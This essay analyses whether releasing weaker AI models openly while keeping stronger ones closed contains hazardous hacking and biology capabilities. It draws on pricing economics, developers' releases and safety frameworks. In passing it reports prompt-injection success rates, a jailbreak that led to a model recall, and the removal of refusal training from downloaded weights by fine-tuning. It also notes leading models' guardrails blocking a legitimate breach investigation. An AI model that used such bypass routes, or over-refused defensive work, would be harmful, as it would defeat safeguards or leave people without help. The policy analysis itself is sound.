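# Open and Closed AI Models: Does Tiered Release Contain Dangerous Capabilities?

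## What tiered release is, and what it is said to achieve

Tiered release is the practice of publishing weaker AI models for anyone to download while keeping stronger ones closed, so that customers can use them only through the developer's own products or a paid interface. Google, for example, publishes its Gemma models and keeps its Gemini models on its own servers. The split is a business decision, but it also seems to improve safety. If the strongest models are the most dangerous, keeping them closed should keep dangerous abilities, mainly in hacking, biology and chemistry, out of files that anyone can copy.

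*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from a Brussels think tank, proposes tiers in which a model's openness depends on how safe it has been shown to be. When companies decide by revenue instead, the safety case for tiered release is that the models they keep closed also happen to be the ones too dangerous to release openly.

### Weights, downloads and paid access

A language model is a fairly short program plus a very long list of numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, at great expense, and they contain whatever the model has learned. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Its 2.8 trillion weights came in 1.56 terabytes of files, as the software developer Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), and can fit on a portable hard drive.

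Anyone with the files can run the model and change it. The download page for *GLM-5.3*, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, lists software for running it locally and settings such as how much it reasons before answering, all of which the user chooses. Running a model this size still takes powerful hardware. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise, which for now concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety and governance. Because Z.ai publishes some of the strongest open weights itself, its admissions about their risks are stronger evidence than a critic's claims would be.

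People often call such models "open source", but the term is usually wrong because the developer withholds the training data and pipeline, so outsiders can't rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly affects the hazard, since the weights alone are enough to use the model and retrain it.

Customers of a closed model never hold its weights. They send text to the developer's machines, which run the model and return the answer, so the developer can intervene in any request. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguards this allows as layers: training the model to refuse, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and monitoring of how people use the product. These safeguards can fail. In tests that developers reported, attackers who inserted hostile instructions into a model's input succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. But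 the developer of a hosted model can fix a weakness and ban the account used to find it. Refusal training is the only one of these layers that remains in downloaded weights, and the person who downloads them can train it away.

### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer can still withdraw a closed model after release, as the US company Anthropic did in June 2026. On 12 June the government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, released three days earlier, and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by withdrawing both models from every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood the reason to be a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards, but considered the findings minor and the recall unjustified.

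The government lifted the order on 30 June, and the models returned the next day with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's figures, the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than the old one.

A developer that has published weights can do none of this. Copies spread from user to user, and a corrected version helps only where people choose to install it. Licence terms are a weak substitute. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional", because a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI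 Safety Research Priorities* adds that the risks also cross borders irreversibly, and for that reason treats misuse of open weights as a matter of shared international interest.

Opening a model is a permanent decision that affects everybody, whereas a company that wrongly keeps one closed can release it later. This favours waiting when in doubt, but waiting has drawbacks, because defenders sometimes need a model that doesn't refuse their requests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model repository Hugging Face said it had used Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after the guardrails on leading US models blocked its requests.

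### The tiers in late 2026

"Open" and "closed" no longer describe the choices very well. By late 2026 there were four levels of access.

The most permissive tier is open weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a current example. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company introduced it in October 2026 as its most capable open-weight model in its size class and promised to release the weights by 4 November.

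The next tier consists of closed models that any customer can use, with safeguards in place. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is in this tier. The tier above is restricted to selected customers and includes Claude Mythos 5.2, which organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research must apply to use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, which is why Anthropic is willing to sell it to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes a similar scheme at OpenAI, in which only vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners get the company's cyber-capable models without restrictions.

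The last tier consists of internal models, which only the developer's staff can use. Outsiders mostly learn of them afterwards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were internal until 9 November, and during that time Anthropic's engineers used them for software migrations that the company says would not have been feasible without them. The Singapore Consensus's research priorities include ways for outside authorities to learn when an internal deployment crosses a regulatory threshold.

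The pairing of Fable and Mythos complicates the safety case because the public can send requests, through a set of filters, to a model with the full hazardous capability. Axios reports that in Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. The capability is kept from the public because the weights stay on servers whose owner runs the filters.

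Models also move between tiers. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, gave selected security partners access first, and held back the weights for two weeks of testing. It then published them, although it had acknowledged that it could not control what people did with them afterwards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with the standing registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

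### Containment and delay

People make two different claims for tiered release. The first is containment, meaning that hazardous capabilities never reach models that anyone can download. The second is delay, meaning that these capabilities reach such models later than they otherwise would. Evidence that open models are months behind closed ones supports delay but not containment, and arguments about openness often shift from one claim to the other.

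Two further confusions make the slide easier. One is between a firm's own open tier and the open frontier, meaning the most capable open-weight models from any developer. A company can be careful about what it publishes without changing what people can get, because someone who wants a capable open model will download the best one available. One firm's restraint lowers the open frontier only if that firm would otherwise have released the most capable open model, and then only to the level of the next-best release. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that one company can publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another judges too dangerous to open.

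The other confusion is between a hazard threshold and a score gap. A hazard threshold is a level of capability above which unrestricted access is unacceptable. A score gap is the difference between the best closed model and the best open model at a given time. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 on a test of hacking skill, the best open one scores 90, and the threshold is 110. If both gain 10 points every six months, the gap stays at 10, but the open model still reaches the threshold after a year. The closed model reaches it after six months, so the gap provides only a six-month delay.

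Some companies set themselves relative standards. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Whenever another developer advances that frontier, Moonshot's rule allows it to publish more capable models. A decent argument for such a rule, known as marginal risk, is that one more tool adds little harm if equally good ones are already cheap and easy to get. The argument is weaker when the existing tool is a hosted model behind filters, because publishing equally capable weights gives people the same capability without the filters. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk from one release to the next can compound, even when each release looks acceptable by itself.

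Their own method for setting a threshold is more demanding. They weigh the capability, the settings in which people will deploy the model and the actors who might misuse it against society's capacity to absorb harm. Because open release gives every kind of actor access at once, they conclude that a given capability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open model than in a closed one. This threshold can rise when defences improve, but not just because closed models do.

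### The containment argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the case that tiered release contains hazardous capabilities has five premises.

1. *A firm with both an open and a closed tier gains by keeping them apart.* Without that incentive the separation depends on goodwill, and a change of strategy could end it overnight.
2. *Nobody else opens a model near the top.* This one concerns the whole market, including developers that have no closed tier to protect and governments that want open models to spread.
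3. *The lag is long in hazardous domains too.* The lag is the time an open model takes to match a closed one. An average over many skills can hide a short lag in one of them, and developers can push a single skill: Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, as Axios reported.
4. *Selling access does not hand the capability over.* Customers keep the answers they pay for, and someone who collects enough of them can use them to train another model. The name for this is distillation.
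5. *Nobody can raise an open model past the threshold after release.* A model that is safe on the day of publication may not stay so if further training on a targeted set of data or tasks, known as fine-tuning, can add what it lacks.

The fifth premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because it has to hold against the most capable group that tries to extract dangerous capabilities, for as long as the files are in circulation. Tse and colleagues argue that an evaluator should judge open weights by what a well-resourced actor could extract from them, rather than by how the model behaves as released. It helps little that few people have such resources, because one skilled team can modify the model and post the result for everyone else.

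Containment requires all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 33%. The 80% is invented, and the premises are surely not independent (distillation, if it works well, also shortens the lag), but an argument that depends on five premises can be weak even when each one sounds plausible. The argument also assumes that nobody steals the closed weights, which is a risk for every closed model, whether or not its maker publishes the weights of other models.

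Even if all five premises are true, they establish a long delay rather than permanent containment. As long as open models keep improving, they will eventually pass any fixed threshold, however far ahead closed models are by then. Permanent containment requires a further premise, either that open models stop improving in the hazardous skill or that defences improve fast enough to keep the threshold above what those models can do.

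### The weaker argument

Under the delay argument, tiered release can still succeed if rival firms release strong open models, distillation works and fine-tuning adds some capability, as long as all of this together takes long enough for people to prepare. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks the lag between open and closed models on its page *Open-weight models*, has put it at three to seven months, depending on the date and the skill.

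The lag between closed and open models is useful to the extent that people adapt to a capability before it becomes freely available. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes adaptation as a repeating cycle: identify and assess a risk, identify and assess possible responses, then put the suitable ones in place and measure whether they work. Closed models help with the first step, since they show what open models will probably be able to do next, and restricted early access can help defenders with the third.

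But the lag begins when a closed model acquires the capability, even if nobody outside the company knows about it yet. If the model is used only internally for months, the developer has a head start and the public may have none. Even people who know about the capability may not use the lag to prepare. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists measures that would make societies more resilient, but finds little concrete evidence so far on how well they work against AI risks. Some of its measures against cyberattacks, such as finding and patching weak points or keeping offline backups, can be started by a single organisation within a week. Its measures against biological attacks include screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling vaccines, which require many companies or a government, so a lag that is ample for the cyber measures may be far too short for these.

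## Why a firm gives away a weaker model and sells a stronger one

The first premise of the containment argument is that a firm with both an open and a closed model gains by keeping the open one clearly weaker. Economists call this versioning, which means offering different qualities of one product so that customers sort themselves by what they will pay. They first worked out its logic for printers, plane tickets and financial data. That logic supports the premise but gives only limited support to containment, because the firm gains from the gap between its two models, and the weaker one can become very capable without that gap shrinking.

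### Why sellers make a worse version

A seller who knew what each customer would pay could charge exactly that. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, studied a seller who knows how tastes vary across the market but can't tell buyers apart, and so must offer everyone the same list of qualities and prices. The buyers who care most about quality may then pick a cheap version, so every cheap version limits the price of the expensive one.

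The seller therefore makes the cheap version worse. Suppose casual buyers will pay 1 for an extra unit of quality and keen buyers will pay 3. Starting from the quality that casual buyers would get in a competitive market, the seller removes one unit and lowers the price by 1. Casual buyers are no worse off. For keen buyers, the cheap version is now worth 3 less but costs only 1 less, so the seller can charge them 2 more for the good version. The seller earns 1 less from each casual buyer but saves the cost of producing that unit, and for a small cut these nearly cancel. So some reduction always raises profit. How much the seller reduces quality depends on the mix of buyers, and if there are few casual buyers, the seller may stop serving them.

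Mussa and Rosen assumed that better versions cost more to make. Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, studied manufacturers that deliberately damage part of their output to sell it for less. Varian (1997), in *Versioning Information Goods*, retells their example of IBM's LaserPrinter E, which was the standard printer with an added chip that slowed it from ten pages a minute to five. He also quotes the nineteenth-century French economist Dupuit, who said that a railway company gives third-class passengers carriages without a roof "not because it wants to hurt them, but to frighten the rich". Deneckere and McAfee found that damaging goods can leave everyone better off, since casual buyers might get nothing without a cheap version.

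Information goods suit this strategy well because almost all the cost lies in making the first copy. Varian advises producers to design for the top of the market first and then remove features for everybody else.

### The self-selection constraint

For versioning to work, the customers who value the strong version most have to prefer it at the posted prices. A customer pays for the strong version only if its extra value is at least as large as its extra price:

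*price of strong version − price of weak version ≤ value of strong version − value of weak version*

Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Versioning*, illustrate the self-selection constraint with an information service that has 100 potential customers. Forty are impatient and value immediate information at $100 and delayed information at $40. The other 60 are patient and value them at $50 and $30. If the seller offers only one version, it earns the most by charging $50 for immediate information, which brings in $5,000.

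With two versions, the seller would like to charge $100 for the immediate one and $30 for the delayed one. But at those prices impatient customers would buy the delayed version, because they gain $10 from it and nothing from the immediate one. To sell them the immediate version, the seller has to lower its price to $90. Revenue is then $3,600 from the impatient customers and $1,800 from the patient ones, or $5,400 in total.

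If the seller gives the delayed version away instead, the impatient customers have a free alternative worth $40 and will pay at most $60 for immediate information. The seller can then earn at most $2,400, less than half of what two paid versions earn. An AI developer with a free open tier has accepted this kind of loss, so it must expect some benefit from the open model other than sales.

### What opening a model costs

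Suppose a business values a developer's closed model at 100 and the developer's open model at 40, after subtracting the cost of running the open model. Because the open model is free, the business will pay at most 60 for the closed one. A rival's free model limits the price in the same way, and the limit depends only on whichever free model the business values more.

| Closed model is worth | Firm's open model is worth | Rival's open model is worth | Highest closed price |
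|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | none | 100 |
| 100 | 40 | none | 60 |
| 100 | none | 35 | 65 |
| 100 | 40 | 35 | 60 |
| 160 | 40 | 35 | 120 |
| 160 | 80 | 35 | 80 |

Without a rival, opening the model costs the firm 40 for every customer of its closed model. If a rival already gives away a model worth 35, the firm could charge at most 65 for its closed model anyway, so opening costs only 5 per customer. A firm's best open tier therefore tends to rise with what its rivals give away. Opening a model no better than the rival's doesn't reduce closed revenue, but it probably gains the firm little, since developers can use the rival's model.

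Dall'Ara and Sartori (2024), in *Screening in Digital Monopolies*, reach a stronger version of this result. In their model, each firm pays to develop its best version, can then degrade copies at no cost, and competes on price. Competition drives the price to zero for any quality that a second firm can also make, so the free tier matches the second-best firm's best version, and only the leader earns revenue, from the quality above that level. Real AI companies that trail the leader do charge for their models, partly because running a model costs money. But competition probably does push firms toward giving away weaker models, and rivals that sell closed models add to this pressure. If a competitor sells a closed model worth 100 for 50, customers can already get a net benefit of 50 elsewhere, so the firm can open a model worth up to 50 without lowering the price of the model it sells.

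The firm can also release a better open model as its closed model improves. If the closed model's value rises from 100 to 160, the firm can replace an open model worth 40 with one worth 80 and still raise the closed model's price from 60 to 80.

A firm that improves its closed model may not want to release a better open one. If the closed model is worth 160 and the firm keeps its open model at 40, it can charge 120. Each point of open quality above the rival's level lowers the closed price by one point, whether the closed model is worth 100 or 160, so a better closed model makes the lost revenue easier to afford but does not reduce it. In Dall'Ara and Sartori's model, a monopolist that improves its top version leaves the cheaper versions unchanged and charges more for the top one. The optimal quality of the open model rises with that of the closed model only if some other factor is involved.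 The firm might want a certain margin on each customer and spend the rest on gaining users, or developers might lose interest in an open model that falls too far behind the best closed ones. Both are plausible for AI companies, but neither follows from the self-selection constraint.

The pricing problem doesn't include a hazard threshold, since every number in the table is what a customer would pay. If the threshold is 70, the firm with models worth 100 and 40 has a safe open tier, but the firm with models worth 160 and 80 doesn't, even though the gap between its models is wider and it earns more. A forecast that closed models will pull further ahead therefore doesn't show that the models firms release openly will be safe.

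### Which skills a firm holds back

Versioning could still help with safety if the skills firms remove from the cheap version were the dangerous ones. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) works out which kinds of damage are profitable when both versions cost the same to supply. If every buyer values the weak version at the same fraction of the strong one, selling the weak version never raises profit. The ideal weak version gives low-paying customers nearly everything they want and serves high-paying customers badly. Cheap air fares that required a Saturday night away came close to this ideal, because tourists were staying for the weekend anyway and business travellers wanted to go home.

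A developer that followed this pricing rule would keep the capabilities its best-paying customers care about out of its open model. In hacking, these overlap with the dangerous capabilities, because companies pay well for models that can work through large bodies of code, and finding flaws in code takes much of the same skill. In biology the overlap looks much smaller. If a business would pay 100 for a model, and only 1 of that is for help with dangerous laboratory work, removing that help from the open model raises the closed model's price by at most 1. This reasoning is inferred from the pricing rule, not measured, but it suggests that the commercial motive protects better against hacking than against biological weapons.

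McAfee also describes a cheap Sharp DVD player that could play European discs, but the plastic cover on its remote control hid the necessary button. Enthusiasts cut a hole in the cover. The developer of a small open model usually trains it as a separate network, so its files don't contain the strong model's full abilities and it isn't a damaged good of this kind. But refusal training is rather like the plastic cover, because the model still has the skill and someone who has the files can get at it.

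### Why the weak version is open at all

Versioning explains why a firm offers a weak model beside a strong one, but not why it publishes the weak model's weights. A cheap hosted model would satisfy the same constraint and keep the safeguards in place. OpenAI offers such a model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertises as close in intelligence to its GPT-6 Astra model at one-fifth of Astra's standard price. Dall'Ara and Sartori's free tier is likewise free only in price.

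*When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?* finds that a seller with one product and no rivals profits from adding a weaker version if that version, sold alone, would win a larger share of the market than the strong one would. An open model may reach people whom a hosted one can't, such as those who want to keep their data on their own machines. But if the model is free, the firm earns nothing directly from them.

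Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, a 2026 newsletter essay, argues that very few companies have a real monetary reason to build open models, and that it would be "business suicide" for a company that sells access to a hosted model to publish that model's weights. A good open model brings a company use and attention quickly, without a sales force. Some firms also earn money from products or services around a free model, which gives them different incentives. For a firm that mainly sells access to its best model, the benefits are vague enough that it could abandon its open tier as readily as improve it.

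### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in August 2025. It came in two sizes, and the larger performed close to o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI was selling at the time.

The release fits the pricing account quite well. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the Chinese company DeepSeek shook the industry that January with a cheap, capable open model. The same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese developers followed DeepSeek with open models. Because customers now had decent free alternatives, opening another model cost OpenAI less than it would have a year earlier. OpenAI also planned to release GPT-5 in the same month as its open model. An open model near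 o4-mini was a smaller threat to revenue once customers could buy something much better.

OpenAI was careful about what it gave away with gpt-oss. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said the company built it only from publicly known architectural components. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, came close to stating the versioning problem when he told Goldman that companies releasing such models try to be useful to developers while minimising the leak of intellectual property and the risk to their core business.

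The same facts are also consistent with other motives. Altman said he wanted the world to build on American technology based on democratic values. Goldman herself treats the release as a response to open competitors, which could mean that OpenAI was competing for influence as much as it was thinking about prices. It is also unclear exactly where gpt-oss stood against its rivals, because OpenAI declined to publish a comparison with the Chinese open models.

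The pricing account does not easily explain what OpenAI did next. OpenAI's list of releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026 has nine entries and no open-weight model. On the simplest reading of the account, OpenAI should have opened something stronger, because rivals' free models and its own closed models both improved greatly in the following year. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, OpenAI's August 2026 report on its own chip, still uses the larger gpt-oss as a test model. One possible explanation is that strong free rivals raise the standard an open model has to meet. A model below their level costs OpenAI no closed revenue but attracts few users, while a model above it costs OpenAI money on every customer who would otherwise pay more. A firm with little to gain from either may stop releasing open models.

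### Google's Gemma

Google has kept its open tier going. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page describes the family as lightweight models built from the same technology as Gemini, and Farabet and Lacombe (2026), in *Inside the Gemmaverse*, announced in August that Gemma had passed one billion downloads. Google DeepMind's documentation, *Google Gemma Open Models*, offers developers a version of the current generation, Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, about one-ninetieth the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Lacombe and Martins (2026), in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, present a smaller version for laptops.

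Size is a good dimension for versioning by McAfee's standard. A model that runs on a laptop is very useful to a student, or to a company with private data and a simple, repetitive task, but it is a poor substitute for Gemini if a business wants an agent to do long, difficult work. Google also has an innocent reason to give away small models, since few people own the hardware to run large ones. We can't tell from Gemma's size alone which reason matters more.

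But Google seems to hold Gemma further back than the pricing problem requires. Earlier in 2026, Interconnects judged Gemma a major step down in quality from Qwen, Alibaba's family of small open models. If that is right, customers already had a better free alternative, and Google could have raised Gemma to Qwen's level without lowering Gemini's price. Google may have seen no benefit in paying to train a better model, or it may have been cautious. The essay also cites investor Bill Gurley's 2011 argument that Google gives away products such as Android and Chrome to protect its search business, while keeping its search and advertising code closed. On that view, Gemma has to be useful enough to keep developers close to Google, but it doesn't have to be the best open model.

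Google can also make Gemma better at one task without making it a rival to Gemini. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) describes a December release, built on Gemma 4, that predicts how cells respond to drugs. This medical skill is not evidence of a dangerous one, but it shows that a weaker general model can be a strong specialist. An open model's general quality is therefore an unreliable guide to its abilities in biology.

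### When safety enters the calculation

Companies consider risk as well as price when they choose their open tier. They may face lawsuits or lose customers after a disaster, and several have written safety policies that restrict what they release. These considerations add a hazard term to the firm's choice that the pricing problem leaves out.

Liability deters a firm only to the extent that the firm expects to pay. Suppose, using invented figures, that opening a model adds $5 million to profit and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, so society loses unless other people gain at least $5 million from the release. But a firm that expects to pay a tenth of any damage weighs only $1 million in expected payments against $5 million in profit, so it releases the model. Expecting to pay such a low share of the damage is realistic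 because a court may struggle to trace an attack to a model that someone downloaded and retrained, and no firm can pay more than it owns.

Reputation may matter more to a company with two tiers than to one that only publishes weights. OpenAI and Google have paying customers who could leave after a scandal, and governments can also interfere with their closed products. They may therefore be more cautious than the pricing problem alone would suggest, though how much more is hard to say.

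Internal policy is the most visible of these pressures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its safety policy. OpenAI defines a model at this level as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. The policy requires stronger safeguards for such a model. OpenAI launched Astra as a closed model two days after the announcement, so the designation changed the conditions of sale but did not prevent it. The same requirement would restrict an open-weight release much more, because a company can't monitor users or ban their accounts once they run the model on their own hardware.

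Such a policy limits how capable the firm's open models can be. It changes what the firm releases only when the model that is best for business would exceed the limit, in which case the firm opens the strongest model the policy allows. Safety was part of OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss. The company tested the model for hazardous capabilities first and then released it.

We can use the earlier numbers to see what a binding ceiling costs a firm. Suppose that hazard rises with general quality, and that the policy forbids opening any model worth more than 70. The ceiling doesn't affect a firm with a closed model worth 100 that wants to open one worth 40. A firm with a closed model worth 160 that wants to open one worth 80 has to stop at 70. It loses some of the users it hoped to attract, but it can charge 90 for its closed model instead of 80, so the ceiling costs it fairly little.

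Now suppose a rival gives away a model worth 80. The firm can charge no more than 80 whatever it does, so holding its own open model at 70 no longer supports its price, and most developers will prefer the rival's. The firm therefore loses users through caution and gains no extra revenue. Its caution also protects the public less, because more capable weights are already public, and the firm can cite the marginal-risk argument to justify releasing a stronger open model. In late 2026, the companies whose caution could lower the open frontier were developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai, not OpenAI or Google.

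## Why some developers open their strongest models

The second premise of the containment argument is that nobody else opens a model near the top in capability, but several companies did in 2026. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated it in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. Moonshot opened the larger Kimi K3 in July, and DeepSeek published new weights for its V4-Pro in August. All three companies were also selling the models they gave away.

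The versioning account can't explain why some developers open their strongest models, because it assumes that a firm protects the product it charges for. These developers have other motives for publishing their best work, but they could still start withholding it if those motives fade or the funding runs out.

### How few open developers it takes

The open frontier depends on the most capable developer that publishes its model, not on the typical developer. Suppose six developers have models that score 100, 98, 96, 94, 92 and 90 on some test. If only the fifth publishes its model, the open frontier is 92.

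If each of the six developers independently has a 0.9 probability of keeping its best model closed, the chance that all six do so is 0.9^6, or 53%. If they face the same decision again with the next generation of models, the chance that all six keep their best models closed both times is 28%.

The 0.9 is a made-up figure, and real developers respond to each other's choices. Baidu, one of the Chinese companies that followed DeepSeek in opening their models, gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A new law or a serious accident could instead push all developers toward closed models. If the six always made the same choice, the chance that all stay closed would be 90%.

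But a developer may also open its model because the others haven't, since it then gets all the users who want an open model. *Mixed Source* (Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes, 2011) modelled competition between two software firms and found that firms with products of similar quality tend to pick different business models. In the extreme case, where no two of the six developers ever open at once, the chance that all stay closed falls to 40%. So if each developer has a 90% chance of staying closed, the chance that all six do can be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on how their choices are linked.

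### The record of open core

Software companies have given away valuable products for decades. An open-core business, for example, gives away a base product and charges for a stronger or more convenient one. Lerner and Tirole (2002) showed in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* that a company gains by releasing its code when the extra profit on whatever it sells alongside exceeds the profit it could have made from the code itself. They concluded that the temptation is strongest for a company that is too small to compete in the main market or has fallen far behind the leader, because it gives up little by releasing its code.

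A well-known weakness of open core is that anyone can sell the convenient version. MongoDB gave away its database and earned money from hosting it, but then large cloud companies began to host free databases too. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the licences of Chinese models, says that MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp all changed their licences from 2018 onwards for this reason. Redis, another database company, followed in 2024.

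The new licences didn't apply to code that was already public. Amazon took the last open version of Elastic's search software and continued it as OpenSearch, and a group of companies did the same with Redis under the name Valkey. Elastic and Redis later offered an open-source licence again.

AI developers have one advantage over these companies. Outside programmers can keep improving a database for years at modest cost, but keeping a downloaded model competitive with next year's models takes expensive training. When a developer stops publishing its models, the best open models may therefore not improve until someone else pays to train a better one.

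MongoDB reserved some features for paying customers, whereas Z.ai and Moonshot mostly charge for running the same model they give away. Customers pay because the model is hard to run themselves. Just loading Kimi K3 takes a full server of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to Lambert and Brand in *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast. Interconnects reports very high demand for the two companies' coding subscriptions and expects most people to keep paying for a cheap interface instead of working out how to run the model.

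Open core is worst for containment when the company sells convenience, because the company then has no commercial reason to make the free model weaker. Every improvement to the model also improves the service it sells.

### Free models and the products around them

Some companies gain from a free model even if they earn nothing from running it, because they sell a complement, a product that becomes more valuable when another is cheap. In an investor's memo, *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI*, Gee (2026) gives an example from 1995. Intel had about 85% of the processor market and wanted computers to be cheaper so that people would buy more of them. Cutting its processor prices would have meant earning less on each one, so it started making motherboards instead, took about 15% of that market and pushed motherboard prices down.

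Nvidia has a commercial reason to support open models, much as Intel had one to make motherboards. Cheap, capable models increase demand for the chips that run them. Gee puts Nvidia's commitment to training its own open-weight models at $26 billion. Interconnects doubts that most companies can make money from open models, but calls selling more chips "the one great reason to be open".

Suppose a hypothetical chip maker sells $200 billion of chips a year and keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit. If it spends $5 billion a year on open models, it breaks even when they raise its chip sales by $10 billion, or 5%. A start-up that hoped to earn $5 billion a year from an open model would have to build a very large business from nothing.

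But closed developers also buy Nvidia's chips, so a customer who switches from a closed model to an open one may not increase demand for them. Nvidia may still prefer the switch, because Google and OpenAI design their own chips, while the smaller firms that run open models have to buy theirs.

A seller of complements needs good free models to exist, but it doesn't have to make the best one. Nvidia can sell chips to people who run Kimi K3 without paying to train it. Nvidia has more reason to pay for open models if Chinese models move to Chinese hardware. Lambert and Brand mention that the Chinese developer of LongCat says it trained its latest model entirely on domestic chips. Although Nvidia has the clearest motive to pay for open models, Lambert did not count its Nemotron models among the close competitors of the best open models in July 2026.

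Cloud companies have a similar motive, since they rent out the computers that people run models on. Lambert and Brand think Alibaba's small Qwen models are very successful because they bring developers to its cloud. But customers can run the same free model on a rival's cloud, so Alibaba also has a reason to keep its best model for itself.

### Why latecomers open their best work

Moonshot, founded in 2023, kept its first Kimi model closed. The technology policy blog Interconnected reports that the model attracted so little interest that the company opened the later ones. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that Kimi models were cheap and worked well. The release of K3 made the front page of the *New York Times*.

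A new developer gives up little by opening a model, because the loss depends on how many customers it already has. In the previous section's pricing example, opening a model cost the firm 40 for each customer of its closed model. At that rate, a firm with a million customers loses 40 million, and a firm with a thousand loses 40,000. *Mixed Source* likewise finds that firms with lower-quality products are generally more willing to open some of their technology.

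Such a company also struggles to attract customers in other ways. It could offer a closed model at a low price, but every answer uses computing power, and the company has little of it. Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups after K3's launch. If the weights are public, other companies can serve customers the developer lacks the computing power to serve. Businesses that would never send confidential data to an unknown company in China can still use a model with open weights. Outsiders can also check the developer's claims, as CAISI did when it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

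None of this works with a mediocre model. By October 2026 there were many open models to choose from. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that Chinese companies had released more than twenty that were better than any open Western model, excluding two American releases from that same week. A newcomer that wants attention in this market has to publish its best model. A hazard threshold affects this choice only if the company or a government imposes one.

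A company also has less reason to open its models once doing so has won it many paying customers. It then has business to lose, and may start to close its models. But by then another company may have fallen behind and decided to open its own. The best open models can therefore keep improving even if no single company stays open for long.

### Changes of policy

Meta has changed course on open models more than once. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". According to Epoch AI's summary, he argued that open models protect privacy, become safer because many people examine them, and improve through other people's work. Meta then backed away from this position. It reportedly discussed abandoning its largest open model, Llama 4 Behemoth, in favour of a closed one, and reportedly planned to keep the weights of its next generation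 to itself.

In August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, along with an essay in which Zuckerberg warned against leaving superintelligence under the control of a few companies or governments (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). Three weeks later the company would not say whether it would open the stronger Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October it released Muse Spark Open, which Lambert calls the strongest American open model by quite some margin.

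Meta's releases changed much more over these two years than Zuckerberg's stated principles did, so the company's market position may explain the releases better. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving a model away, and it has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company in that position has good reasons to open its models, but it may reconsider whenever it thinks it has one that people would pay for.

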